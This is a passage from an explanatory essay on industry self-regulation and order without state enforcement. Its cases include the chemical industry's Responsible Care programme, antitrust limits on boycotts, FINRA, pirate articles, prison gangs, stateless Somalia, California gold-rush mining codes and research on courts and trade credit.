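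King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report when spilled, so that more dangerous chemicals counted for more. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much each plant would normally release in a given year, based on its size and its part of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and estimated releases, so large plants didn't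 look dirty just for being large.

The companies that were members in 1990 polluted more than others of their size and type. They were also bigger, better known and more focused on chemicals, as we would expect if companies join when they have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores slightly more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared how fast each group cut its total toxic releases before and after the programme began. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. When they compared individual plants instead of whole companies, the rate rose by about 13 points for non-members' plants and about 6 for members'.

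The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in members' scores was no longer statistically significant. That test is demanding, because the effect of membership can be estimated only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may have reported their releases more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The codes also covered worker safety and emergency planning, not just toxic releases.

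Another objection, which King and Lenox themselves mention, is that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by almost half over the decade, and non-members led the acceleration of that decline. If so, the programme did some good, but through outside pressure rather than members' discipline.

Responsible Care corresponds to the case in the invented industry of 20 companies where everyone faces the threat but nobody imposes the extra penalty of 5. King and Lenox add a reason why a programme like this is harder to run than a fishery. Overfishing harms fishers directly, but pollution harmed the chemical companies mainly through their reputation, and a trade association can try to repair a reputation without reducing the pollution. INPO had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care, less commercial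 rivalry between them, and the NRC to back it. King and Lenox concluded that programmes like these probably need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be officials, independent auditors or campaigners with good data.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the trade association's reply in The Chronicle (Duke)'s *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required independent certification of members' management systems, but certifying a company's system for managing waste does not set a limit on the waste. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. This suggests that the industry took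 the criticism seriously, but his figures stop in 1996 and so can't show whether certification made the plants cleaner.

### Do inspectors make promises more reliable?

Comparing INPO with Responsible Care means comparing two industries that differ in many ways. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, instead studied many American industrial facilities under one regulator. All were subject to the Clean Air Act, and some had promised the EPA that they would look for and report their own violations.

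Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators were inspecting them and their competitors closely, but less likely if regulators had explicitly threatened to punish them before they made it. Perhaps a company that signs up to escape a penalty does only enough to satisfy the official who threatened it. Or perhaps officials threaten the companies they trust least, which would have broken their promises anyway.

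Facilities with a history of violations were much less likely to follow through. An earlier paper by the same researchers, described in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), had found a similar difference in outcomes. On average, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases afterwards, and regulators inspected them less, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records.

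Self-regulation therefore did least for the facilities that most needed to change, and Short and Toffel concluded that it can't replace ordinary enforcement. It may still let regulators spend less time on good companies and more on bad ones, as long as they watch the good ones closely enough to keep them compliant.

### When a boycott is illegal

The members of an industry that wants to enforce its own rules can refuse to buy from, sell to or work with a company that breaks them. If Greif is right, Maghribi merchants could do this freely, but American companies that agree to do it risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade.

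Boycotts are legally suspect because cartels use them too. If a group of sellers agrees to keep prices high and one of them cuts his, the others can punish him by persuading suppliers to cut him off. The threat of this deters sellers from lowering their prices, just as it deters diamond dealers from cheating. Somebody who sees only the boycott can't tell whether its target cheated his partners or charged his customers less.

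Courts have traditionally treated an agreement between competitors to refuse to deal with someone as illegal "per se", meaning illegal whether or not it did any good. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court considered a guild of dress designers who refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild had its own inspectors and tribunals. Its members said they were only stopping piracy, but the Court did not accept this as a defence. It objected that the guild was acting as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and punishments, a phrase that fairly describes private ordering.

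In a 1941 case about sardine fishing at Monterey, California, a federal court applied the same rule to fishers and held a cooperative's boycott illegal per se. The legal scholar Jonathan Adler later criticised the decision because limits on who may fish can protect the stock.

Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, asks what this means for the Diamond Dealers Club, whose members by then handled more than 95 per cent of the diamonds entering the United States. The dealers who shut out a defaulter are also his competitors, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1998 that the per se rule still covers some boycotts among direct competitors. So the best-known example of private order in America might violate antitrust law.

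Richman thinks it usually shouldn't be. If courts are as bad at collecting diamond debts as he believes, dealers who couldn't threaten to exclude defaulters would give each other much less credit, and buyers would be worse off. He wants judges to apply the "rule of reason", which weighs a restriction's benefits against its harm to competition, and to compare the boycott with the other ways of enforcing a deal that are actually available.

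He accepts that this power is open to abuse. He uses disputes in the New York diamond trade from 1952 to 2006 to describe the temptation to punish efficient newcomers, protect leading dealers' profits or pursue aims unrelated to business. A judge who applies the rule of reason has to distinguish these uses from honest ones, the difficult inquiry that the per se rule was meant to avoid.

The courts have moved some way toward his position. In 1985, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, the Supreme Court declined to condemn a buying cooperative automatically for expelling a member. It said the stricter rule would apply if the cooperative had market power or controlled something a business needed to compete. This gives industry bodies only limited help, because expulsion is a weak punishment when members don't need the group.

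The law forbids agreements, so it leaves room for weaker kinds of group punishment. If a cotton mill ignores an arbitration award and each merchant decides on his own to demand cash, the merchants haven't agreed on anything. Gossip followed by separate decisions is legally safer than a vote to boycott, although sharing information can also get rivals into legal trouble. A poor INPO grade similarly embarrasses a company and raises its insurance premiums without anyone refusing to sell it anything.

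Competition law may also help explain why Responsible Care had so little force. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules limit the penalties an industry can impose on its members. But the association had written expulsion into its own policy and never tried it, so the law can't be the whole explanation. It seems at least as likely that nobody wanted to expel a member who paid dues and supported the association's lobbying. AI companies that want to slow down together have since faced the same question of what the law permits.

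### Private power with a public supervisor

A government can resolve the conflict by authorising the private punishment and supervising it. American stockbrokers work under such an arrangement through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members). Congress provided for bodies of this kind in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. According to Live Science, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI resembling FINRA.

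FINRA writes rules, inspects brokerage firms and brings cases against those that break the rules. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individuals from the business. With few exceptions, federal law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. This makes expulsion a far stronger penalty than it was in the chemical industry, where a company could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals.

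The public supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. It must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can change them. A firm that loses before FINRA's panels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In Richman's terms, FINRA belongs in the shadow of the law, though it is privately run, because public officials have the final say.

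Supervision also affects how competition law applies. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct wires to Harold Silver, a Texas broker, without giving him a reason or a hearing. Between ordinary companies, that would have been an illegal boycott. The exchange argued that Congress had given it a duty to regulate its members. The Supreme Court agreed that this duty could justify some collective punishments, but not one imposed in secret that the SEC had no power to review. Courts have since given exchanges more protection from antitrust claims where the SEC actively supervises what they do.

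It is still unclear how much power a private body can hold under such an arrangement. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered FINRA's attempt to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. Expulsion would normally take effect at once, and a firm that has to close may not survive long enough to win its appeal. The court held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't allow a private organisation to put a firm out of business on its own authority. It let FINRA's case against Alpine continue in the meantime.

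## Groups that could not call on the state for help

Pirates, prison gangs, Somali herders after 1991 and the first gold miners in California had no public officials to take their complaints to, whereas brokerage firms and diamond dealers do. If they kept their promises to each other, they did so without a court to enforce them.

People can go without a state's help in three ways. A state is *unused* if it would act on a complaint but nobody makes one. Hobbes's defenders say the ranchers of Shasta County had a state of this kind. A state is *hostile* if it would punish the person who complained. An eighteenth-century admiralty court would not have enforced a pirate's claim to a fair share of loot, and would probably have hanged the pirate who made it. A state is *absent* if it has no officials to act on a complaint or punish the person who made it, as in southern Somalia for most of the 1990s.

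A group under a hostile or absent state can't keep order in the shadow of the law, since no court would enforce its rules. But governments may still influence it. A navy that hunts pirates changes a pirate's prospects if he leaves his crew, and a neighbouring country may buy a stateless herder's cattle. Richman traces the logic of order without law to Machiavelli, who wrote that people "cannot make themselves secure except by being powerful". We should therefore ask where each group's power came from, and whether a government unintentionally supplied some of it.

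### Pirates

Ellickson praised a book by the economist Peter Leeson for challenging Hobbes's view that governments are always essential. One of the book's examples is Caribbean pirates, whom Leeson had studied at length in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). Their heyday was the decade after 1716.

A pirate crew needed someone to give orders in a battle, but a captain with that much power could also starve his men or keep their loot. On merchant ships the law supported the captain, because the owners were on land and wanted him to protect their property from the crew. Pirates had stolen their ships, so they had no owner on land to satisfy and could choose their own captain. They obeyed him in a chase or a fight and could vote him out afterwards. They also elected a quartermaster, who shared out food and plunder and dealt with minor offences. In November 1718 Charles Vane's crew replaced him with their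 quartermaster after he refused to attack a French warship.

Crews also wrote down their rules, called articles. The best-known set belonged to the crew of Bartholomew Roberts and appears in *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724). The captain and quartermaster each took two shares of any prize, other officers took between one and a quarter and one and a half, and ordinary men took one. If a man cheated the company of even a dollar, the others marooned him. If he robbed a shipmate, they slit his nose and ears and put him ashore somewhere he would face hardship. Men who quarrelled had to wait until they reached land, where they could fight with pistols and swords.

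The crew therefore policed itself, with punishments much harsher than a 20-day ban from a trading hall. We don't know how often crews used them. Articles survive from only a few crews, nobody has firmly identified the author of the *General History*, and much of the other evidence comes from men on trial for their lives, who had good reason to say they had joined against their will.

Navies and courts gave these men a reason to stay together. In the repeated game described earlier, where a cheat could still get 1 a year afterwards, honesty paid only if a man valued next year's payoff at least 0.5 times as much as this year's. Suppose a man who leaves a pirate crew faces arrest and the gallows, so he can expect −3 a year instead. The threshold falls to 2/8, or 0.25. The navy also makes each man less likely to survive until next year, which weakens his reason to be honest. But a man who would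 otherwise value next year at 0.9, and has an even chance of surviving to see it, still values it at 0.45. That is above the new threshold, so he stays loyal.

The British government seems to have understood this. In September 1717 George I offered a pardon to pirates who surrendered within a year, and £200 to any who later handed over their captain. If the pardon restored a deserter's later prospects to 1 and the reward raised his gain from betrayal by 2, the threshold would rise to 4/6, or 0.67. Many pirates in the Bahamas took the pardon, and Benjamin Hornigold, one of their leading captains, went on to hunt his former comrades.

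So the hostile state could either unite a crew or divide it, depending on what it offered people who left. It never enforced the articles, and a pirate depended on his shipmates for his proper share.

### Prison gangs

A prisoner who lends another prisoner drugs can't go to court to collect the debt. *Prison Gangs and Polycentric Governance Regimes* points out that officials will not enforce agreements in contraband markets, so inmates have to enforce them. Inmates also supply "public goods" that they demand and officials won't provide, which the abstract says include assaults on sex offenders, former police officers and informants.

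*Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* describes how prison gangs enforce deals by making each gang responsible for its members' debts and conduct. Suppose a prisoner owes 100 to a member of another gang and expects a transfer next month, so his future dealings in the prison are worth only 20 to him. On his own, he would probably not pay. But his gang may have future trade worth 1,000 with the creditor's gang, so it pays the debt itself, makes him work it off, or beats him badly enough to satisfy the other side. The creditor only needs to know which gang the borrower belongs to.

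This explains how strangers can trade on credit in a prison that holds thousands of people who come and go. It also explains why a gang usually punishes its own members. If the creditor's friends attacked the debtor, his gang might feel obliged to defend him, and a small debt could start a riot.

Prisons vary widely in how much prisoners govern themselves. Skarbek (2016), in *Covenants without the Sword?*, argues that prisoners create their own institutions when official governance is insufficient, and that the size and make-up of the prison population determine the form of those institutions. Gossip and ostracism may be enough in a small prison, or in one where people already know each other. In a large and changing population, other prisoners don't know a newcomer's reputation, but a gang can vouch for him.

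*Covenants without the Sword?* compares prisons in places including Brazil, Bolivia, England and Scandinavia, as well as men's and women's prisons in California. The same department runs both the men's and women's prisons, but there are far fewer women, and they haven't formed comparable gangs. This is useful evidence for the theory, although men and women differ in other ways that might matter. Skarbek and Michaluk (2017), in *When inmates make the rules (and enforce them)*, report that prisoners in some Latin American jails have set up governing bodies and even courts. They also say that understaffing in California's prisons leaves gangs to decide much of everyday life.

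It is hard to judge how much violence gangs add to prisons. They beat and stab people as a matter of policy, but they also have a commercial reason to prevent riots, because guards respond to riots by locking everybody in their cells, which stops trade. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, homicides in state prisons fell from 54 per 100,000 inmates in 1980 to 4 in 2002. Gangs spread during those years, so they evidently didn't make prisons ungovernable. But officials also changed how they ran prisons, and the national figures can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to gangs.

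Prison gangs are poor evidence for order without a state, because the state confines their members. A dealer expelled from the Diamond Dealers Club can start a different business in another city, but a prisoner who owes money can't leave, so his creditors can always find him. Confinement makes the gang's threats more reliable, but it also removes a limit on the gang's power, because members who dislike how their leaders treat them can't leave either. The main escape is protective custody, where guards keep threatened prisoners apart from the rest, and the state provides that too.

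Officials also feed the prisoners and decide where each one lives. *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* models the prison's administration as a player, the "warden", who keeps several gangs in competition so that none becomes too strong, and in return tolerates their orderly division of goods.

State power even extends a gang's reach outside the prison. The Mexican Mafia, a California prison gang, can collect payments from drug dealers on the street because they expect to be in the county jail sooner or later, where the gang could hurt them. It uses this threat to enforce deals and settle disputes among street gangs. The gang thus governs dealers who would have little reason to fear it if the police never arrested anybody.

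### Somalia after 1991

In Somalia, by contrast, the central government collapsed altogether. Mohamed Siad Barre had ruled since a coup in 1969. His government nationalised land and industry, made gossip a capital offence and favoured his own clan. Several armed clan movements together drove him out in January 1991.

*Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compared 18 measures of welfare in Somalia in 1985–1990, the last years of Barre's rule, with the same measures in 2000–2005. Fourteen had improved. Infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 60 to 43 per cent, and the share with access to a health facility rose from 28 to 55 per cent. Access to water hadn't changed, while adult literacy, school enrolment and recorded income per head had fallen. Leeson thought the earlier income figure was inflated by foreign aid, spending on weapons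 and factory managers who exaggerated their output.

Somalis relied on *xeer*, a body of customary law that covers marriage, war, the use of resources and agreements between clans. It works together with *diya*, or compensation for wrongs such as murder and theft. If a man kills someone from another group, his relatives traditionally owe the victim's relatives a large payment in livestock, which elders from both sides negotiate. If his relatives refuse to pay, they risk a feud. This shared liability gives them a reason to restrain him beforehand and to make him behave afterwards. Prison gangs use the same principle of group responsibility, but among people who are confined together.

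In the towns, businessmen also funded Islamic courts that had their own militias, and clan militias guarded ports, markets and convoys in return for "taxes". These courts and militias were private only in the sense that no central state ran them, since a militia that controls a road and charges people to use it somewhat resembles a small government.

Leeson's best evidence that people's property was fairly safe comes from the cattle trade. Somalis sell large numbers of cattle across the Kenyan border through brokers called *dilaal*, who guarantee that the animals aren't stolen and have to pay if they are. If theft had become more common, brokers would probably have raised their fees, but the fees didn't change between 1988 and 1998, and were lower on the Somali side of the trade than on the Kenyan side. Over roughly the same period, sales at Garissa, a large market in Kenya, rose from under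 25,000 cattle a year to more than 100,000.

The before-and-after comparison is less convincing. Civil war had broken out in the north in 1988, so the baseline includes the worst part of Barre's rule. But the later period leaves out the worst part of statelessness, the year after the collapse, when war and drought killed 300,000 people. Leeson acknowledges that his figures describe settled anarchy, not the civil war that came first, but someone deciding whether to get rid of a government would have to count both.

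Some of the figures are also hard to believe. In Leeson's data, the share of babies with a low birth weight falls from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, far below the rate in rich countries. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, in *Somalia after state collapse*, found that Somalia's economic performance improved relative to that of other African countries while it was stateless. They too warn readers to treat all the data with extreme caution.

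Leeson checked whether Somalia had merely shared in a general improvement by looking at its neighbours. These are the percentage changes he reports for roughly 1990 to 2005, with a plus sign for improvement:

| | Somalia | Djibouti | Ethiopia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | +5.4 | −15.4 | +9 | −15.6 |
| Infant mortality | +24.4 | +16 | +28.5 | +7.4 |
| Access to water | 0 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +35.6 |
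| Access to sanitation | +44.4 | +3.8 | +333.3 | +7.5 |
| Adult literacy | −20 | No figure | No figure | +3.7 |

Leeson concludes that Somalia improved more than its neighbours on most measures. It improved more than Kenya and Djibouti on life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation, but Ethiopia improved more than Somalia on all three. The comparison with Ethiopia is especially awkward for his argument because rebels there also overthrew a brutal dictatorship in 1991, but replaced it with another government. Perhaps both countries benefited from losing a terrible government, whether or not they replaced it. Leeson claims only that anarchy was better than Barre's rule, and he accepts that a limited government might do better than either.

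Foreign money complicates the comparison further. Aid had paid for almost all of Somali education before 1991, which explains some of the later decline in schooling. By the 2000s, Somalis abroad were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. Leeson replies that Barre had outlawed an earlier system for sending money home, so the growth in these payments resulted partly from his fall. That seems fair, but Somalis abroad earned most of the money in countries with working governments, so it wasn't a product of Somali anarchy.

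Somalia was also not entirely stateless. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991, and Puntland, in the north-east, set up its own administration in 1998. Leeson considers them too weak to count as proper states, and says that both relied mainly on customary law. But the national averages include them, and the UN Development Programme judged that they were doing better than the south. In Somaliland, 45 per cent of people had access to water, compared with 29 per cent in Somalia overall.

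By the late 1990s, most of Somalia was at peace, and for a time war caused about 4 per cent of deaths, roughly as many as childbirth. Leeson observes that the three greatest disruptions of that peace came during attempts to restore a central government. Each faction feared that a rival would capture the new state and use it against the others, as Barre had. In late 2006 an internationally supported government, with help from Ethiopia, fought the Islamic courts for control of the south and took the capital, Mogadishu. Leeson has some reason to blame the attempt to create a state, but the war also shows that Somalia's peace could not survive other governments' interest in the country. An order that cannot withstand an outside army has the weakness that Hobbes attributed to small groups.

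The old state also left behind shillings that Somalis kept using, although no central bank existed to support them. The currency depreciated against the dollar by only about 6 per cent a year between 1991 and 2000, compared with nearly 120 per cent in Barre's last years, largely because nobody could print much more of it. Its value fell when a warlord and later a would-be government imported new notes.

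### Claims in the gold rush

James Marshall found gold in California on 24 January 1848. On 12 February the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, apparently unaware of the discovery, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines without replacing them. The land belonged to the federal government, and according to Umbeck (1977) in *The California Gold Rush*, miners were legally trespassing on it until 1866. Nobody could have removed them, because soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted to dig for gold themselves.

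Umbeck wanted to know whether people in such a place would agree on property rights or simply fight. He first considered what happens if anyone may dig anywhere. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each miner in a ravine makes 20 − *n* dollars a day when *n* miners work there, and could earn 8 elsewhere. Newcomers will keep arriving until there are 12 miners, each making 8, no more than they could earn elsewhere. If six miners kept everyone else out, each would make 14, and together they would earn 36 dollars a day more than in other work.

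They will make an agreement if that gain is worth more than the trouble of negotiating it and keeping trespassers away. Umbeck assumed that this trouble grows as the land becomes more valuable, but not as fast as the gain does. Miners should therefore start writing rules once the ground is rich or crowded enough to justify them. This is roughly what happened. In August 1848, Mason reported that there was room for everyone. After the crowds arrived in 1849, miners held meetings, divided the country into districts and wrote a code for each.

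In later work, Umbeck argued that these agreements were based on force. Most miners had guns, and one armed man was about as dangerous as another. Nobody would accept much less than he could win by fighting, so an agreement would last only if it gave everybody a claim of roughly equal value. Hobbes thought the same rough equality would lead men to attack each other, since each could hope to win, but Umbeck concluded that it led the miners to divide the ground because none of them expected to win a fight.

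The claims were less secure than this suggests. In *Order Without Law?*, Clay and Wright (2004) argue that the codes dealt as much with the rights of people who took over other miners' claims ("claim-jumpers") as with the rights of those who held them. Their chapter in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012) expands on this, examining 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All 52 limited the size of a claim, and 42 required the holder to keep working it. Only 24 had a procedure for resolving disputes, and only four defined when a claim counted as abandoned.

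A miner who left his tools in a hole had a recognised right to come back to it. But if he stopped working for long, the rules allowed someone else to take over, or "jump", his claim. Jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim. Miners argued about what counted as work and whether illness or a dry stream excused stopping. Clay and Wright describe the results as chronic insecurity and litigation.

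Miners voted for rules that made their own property insecure partly because most claims turned out to be poor. A miner usually worked a claim just long enough to find that out, then looked for something better, so he was as likely to want somebody else's idle claim next month as to be defending his own. Latecomers could also vote at the meetings, and they wouldn't have supported a code that let the first arrivals keep everything.

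Clay and Wright still think that the codes controlled violence, so they disagree with Umbeck mainly about what the miners had agreed to. Farmers need to know that they will still own a field at harvest time, but gold miners could manage with an orderly way of taking turns. A rule for when a man has to give up his claim can prevent a fight as well as one that lets him keep it.

The gold rush is also a weaker example of statelessness than it first appears. California became a state in September 1850, and from 1851 its judges could decide mining cases by the miners' own customs and regulations. The 52 early codes therefore come mostly from a period when somebody might enforce them. We know less about the lawless months of 1848 and 1849, when there were far fewer miners. *California Without Law* (2023) reports that even then each town had an *alcalde*, who held the powers of judge, legislator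 and executive.

Many miners also expected a government to arrive and take their side. According to McCurdy's *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866*, they came to California "fully expecting government" to use its resources to enlarge their opportunities. Congress had spent decades giving farmers title to public land they had squatted on, so miners could reasonably hope for the same, and in 1866 Congress granted it. This may be one reason why 42 of the 52 codes provided for someone to keep a record of claims. A written record is useful in a dispute with a neighbour, but it is even more useful if an official may later turn it into a legal title.

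The peace between miners also had severe limits, since their meetings kept order among the people who could vote in them. Eight of the codes restricted foreigners, whom the new state charged $20 a month for permission to dig. Native Californians suffered far worse. Killing, disease and hunger reduced their number from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, and California contributed to the killing by paying militias to hunt them.

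Courts did not guarantee peace either. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay 2005) studies the "squatter wars" over Californian land in the 1850s and 1860s, when property rights were extremely uncertain. The two sides rarely made contracts, though courts would have enforced them.

### Influence without help

These groups show that people can keep rules that no state will enforce. Pirates divided their loot, prisoners repaid their debts, and Somali brokers compensated buyers of stolen cattle. These cases contradict Hobbes if he meant that promises are worth nothing without a sovereign to enforce them.

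These groups don't prove that the mild punishments of Shasta County would work without a state. Ranchers gossiped about a bad neighbour, and only rarely did anything worse. Pirates marooned people, gangs stab them, and a feud could follow if a Somali elder's negotiations failed. A group that shuns someone has to consider how he will respond, and without police he may come back with a gun. It can then be safer to disable him, or to have so many armed relatives that he doesn't try. This favours people with large families or gangs. A member of a small Somali clan may have an excellent case for compensation but nobody strong enough to collect it.

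(Pirates and prisoners were violent people to begin with, so some of the difference may come from who they were. The gold miners are the best evidence against this reasoning, because they had guns and little law but seem to have fought much less than one would expect.)

Governments affected all four groups, but their influence helped to keep order in only some of the cases. Without a navy, pirates could have gone home with their money, and crews would have found it harder to hold men to their articles. Without prison walls, a prisoner could walk away from his debts, but he would also have less need of a gang. Without foreign customers and remittances, Somalia would have been much poorer, though not obviously more violent, and without foreign armies its peace might have lasted longer. Californian miners with no hope of legal title would still have needed some way to share a ravine.

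The Royal Navy was a common danger to the pirates, as a rival gang or a hostile tribe could have been. A defender of Hobbes could say that this made it a common power over them, but Hobbes's sovereign enforces promises, and the navy had no interest in whether Roberts paid his gunner a share and a half.

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a common enemy can hold people together for a while, but that once the enemy is gone, their different interests will set them fighting each other again. The Somali movements that combined against Barre were fighting each other within weeks of his fall, and hundreds of thousands of people died. Most of the country then settled into several years of relative peace with no sovereign and no common enemy, which Hobbes would not have expected. Elders, merchants and militias held power, and each was strong enough to make the others cautious.

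## What happens when courts or penalties are varied

Pirates and diamond dealers differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what a court adds to private order. Economists have tried two closer comparisons. They have surveyed manufacturers in countries that were leaving central planning, where some managers could use the courts and others couldn't. They have also run laboratory games that put people in the same situation and change only the penalty for cheating, with an imitation court that punishes some of the cheats.

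### Managers who could sue and managers who couldn't

In the 1990s the economists John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff, working in some countries with Simon Johnson, asked managers of private manufacturing firms whether they could use the courts to enforce a contract with a customer or supplier. *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order* (McMillan and Woodruff 2000) reports that only 9 per cent of managers in Vietnam said they could, compared with 87 per cent in Romania. The figures for four other countries fell in between.

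In *Courts and Relational Contracts*, Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002) used answers from 1,471 firms in the five European countries to see whether courts affect trust. They measured trust by trade credit, the share of a bill that a seller lets the customer pay after delivery. They asked each firm about its oldest and newest customers to compare the two relationships.

Managers who thought they could use the courts gave about 5 percentage points more of the bill on credit. This effect showed up with new customers but not with long-standing ones, as we would expect from the repeated game. Familiarity mattered more than the courts did. After two months of trading, customers got 12 points more of the bill on credit. Customers whom the seller had first heard about from other manufacturers got about 15 points more, and so did friends and relatives.

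Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked managers whether they would leave their present supplier for an unknown firm that charged 10 per cent less. Managers who believed in the courts were more willing to try the new firm, even for goods made to order, but they were no more likely to break off an established relationship. Courts seem to have encouraged firms to add new partners rather than replace existing ones.

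These firms gave their old customers as much credit where the manager trusted the courts as where he didn't. That is reassuring, because in theory good courts can weaken informal order by giving cheats other people to trade with.

Faith in the courts may have weakened gossip, though. McMillan and Woodruff found that managers with this faith were less likely to say they would hear about a customer's disputes with other firms. They were also somewhat less likely to have found their customers through family and friends, and more likely to have found them through other businesses. A manager who can sue has less reason to ask around, so if the courts later got worse, he might have neither a usable court nor a good source of gossip.

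### Why a manager's opinion is an imperfect measure

All these results depend on what managers believed about the courts, and those beliefs matched other evidence rather poorly. The table compares the managers' answers with the rule-of-law rating that a Wall Street Journal panel of investment professionals gave each country at the end of 1997. The last column gives the average share of a bill that private domestic customers paid after delivery.

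| | Managers who said courts could enforce contracts | Rule of law, out of 10 | Share of bill paid after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 87% | 6.4 | 49% |
| Poland | 73% | 9.0 | 84% |
| Slovakia | 68% | 6.2 | 70% |
| Russia | 56% | 5.4 | 11% |
| Ukraine | 55% | 3.9 | 38% |

Romanian managers had the most faith in their courts, but outsiders rated Poland's legal system much higher and Polish firms extended far more credit. Countries also differ in their banks, customs and rules about credit, so Johnson and colleagues compared each firm with others in the same industry and country.

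Firms in the same country work under the same laws, so differences in law can't explain why their managers disagreed about the courts. Some managers may have had better access to them. Younger managers and those in larger firms were more likely to believe in the courts, and larger firms may have found it easier to afford a lawyer. Other managers may have been wrong about institutions that were changing fast. The comparison is valid in either case, provided that managers acted on what they believed.

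The awkward possibility is that some people are more trusting than others, and think well of both judges and customers. A trusting manager would then give more credit even if the courts had no effect on him. But we would expect him to be generous to old customers too, and the survey found a difference only with new ones. (The reply isn't decisive, because a trusting nature may matter most with strangers.)

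Counting lawsuits would not have been a better measure, because how rarely people use the courts shows little about whether the courts matter to them. Romanian managers were the most likely to say that they could use the courts, but those who had been in a dispute were the least likely to have used them in the latest one.

The outcomes of the lawsuits don't show how useful the courts were either. According to McMillan and Woodruff, firms collected the whole debt in 28 per cent of the disputes they took to court and 40 per cent of those they didn't. The lower rate may mean that going to court was a waste of time, or that firms sued only their worst customers. The relationship ended in 86 per cent of the disputes that reached a court and 53 per cent of the others, much as Macaulay had observed in Wisconsin.

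A study that followed the same firms through a court reform would avoid some of these difficulties, especially if the reform reached some districts before others for reasons unrelated to business. The surveys collected answers from each firm about its customers only once, so they can't show how a manager would have behaved if his own courts had improved.

### Private penalties without a usable court

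In Vietnam, where almost no firms could sue, firms still gave credit but chose carefully who got it. McMillan and Woodruff found in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* that a firm was more willing to trust a customer who would have trouble finding another supplier. Firms also gave more credit to customers they had traded with for longer, had inquired about beforehand, or had met through other businesses.

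Some Vietnamese managers were reluctant to punish a customer who didn't pay. A wholesaler owed one manager 60 million dong, about $5,500. The manager considered hiring private collectors but decided against it because it would have damaged his relationships with other customers. Another manager said people did business with him because they thought "you will not kill them when they have difficulties".

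Such a creditor has to convince everyone else that his customer cheated, or they may conclude that he is hard to deal with. A court ruling could help him even if he collected nothing, because his other customers would learn from it who was at fault. In the early 1990s, official enforcement didn't work in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang, so some courts there used a reputational sanction to get their own judgments paid, threatening to expose debtors in the newspapers.

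Groups can also strengthen a penalty privately. Japanese banks once had a loose understanding that they would warn each other about customers who defaulted. In 1894 they set up a clearinghouse whose members all had to stop dealing for two years with anyone who dishonoured a cheque or a note twice within six months. Defaults fell substantially, which McMillan and Woodruff take as evidence that the informal arrangement had worked less well.

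Under the old understanding, a bank that kept a profitable defaulter as a customer broke no rule. The case is only a before-and-after comparison, and other things about Japanese banking may have changed in the same years.

### Talk and fines over a shared resource

Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher decides who faces which penalty. Elinor Ostrom, who had studied the California water users and many other groups in the field, used experiments to test Hobbes's claim that covenants need a sword. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had players draw on a common resource, where each person's use left less for the rest.

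An invented example shows the difficulty. Four people can spend their time on a shared fishing ground or on other work that pays 5 an hour. An hour of fishing earns 25 minus half the total hours the four fish. If each fishes for 5 hours, each earns 15 an hour and so gains 50 over what he would have earned in other work. Someone who secretly fishes for 8 hours raises his own gain to 68 and cuts everyone else's to 42.5. But if all four fish for 8 hours, each gains only 32. Economists would call this a yield of 64 per cent, because the group has gained 128 of a possible 200.

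Ostrom and colleagues varied what the players could do about this. In some groups, players could talk once or repeatedly but couldn't punish anyone who broke an agreement. In others, they couldn't talk but could penalise each other repeatedly. In a third set, they could talk once and then impose penalties. No outside authority enforced their agreements. The article concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that *Self-Governance Is Possible*.

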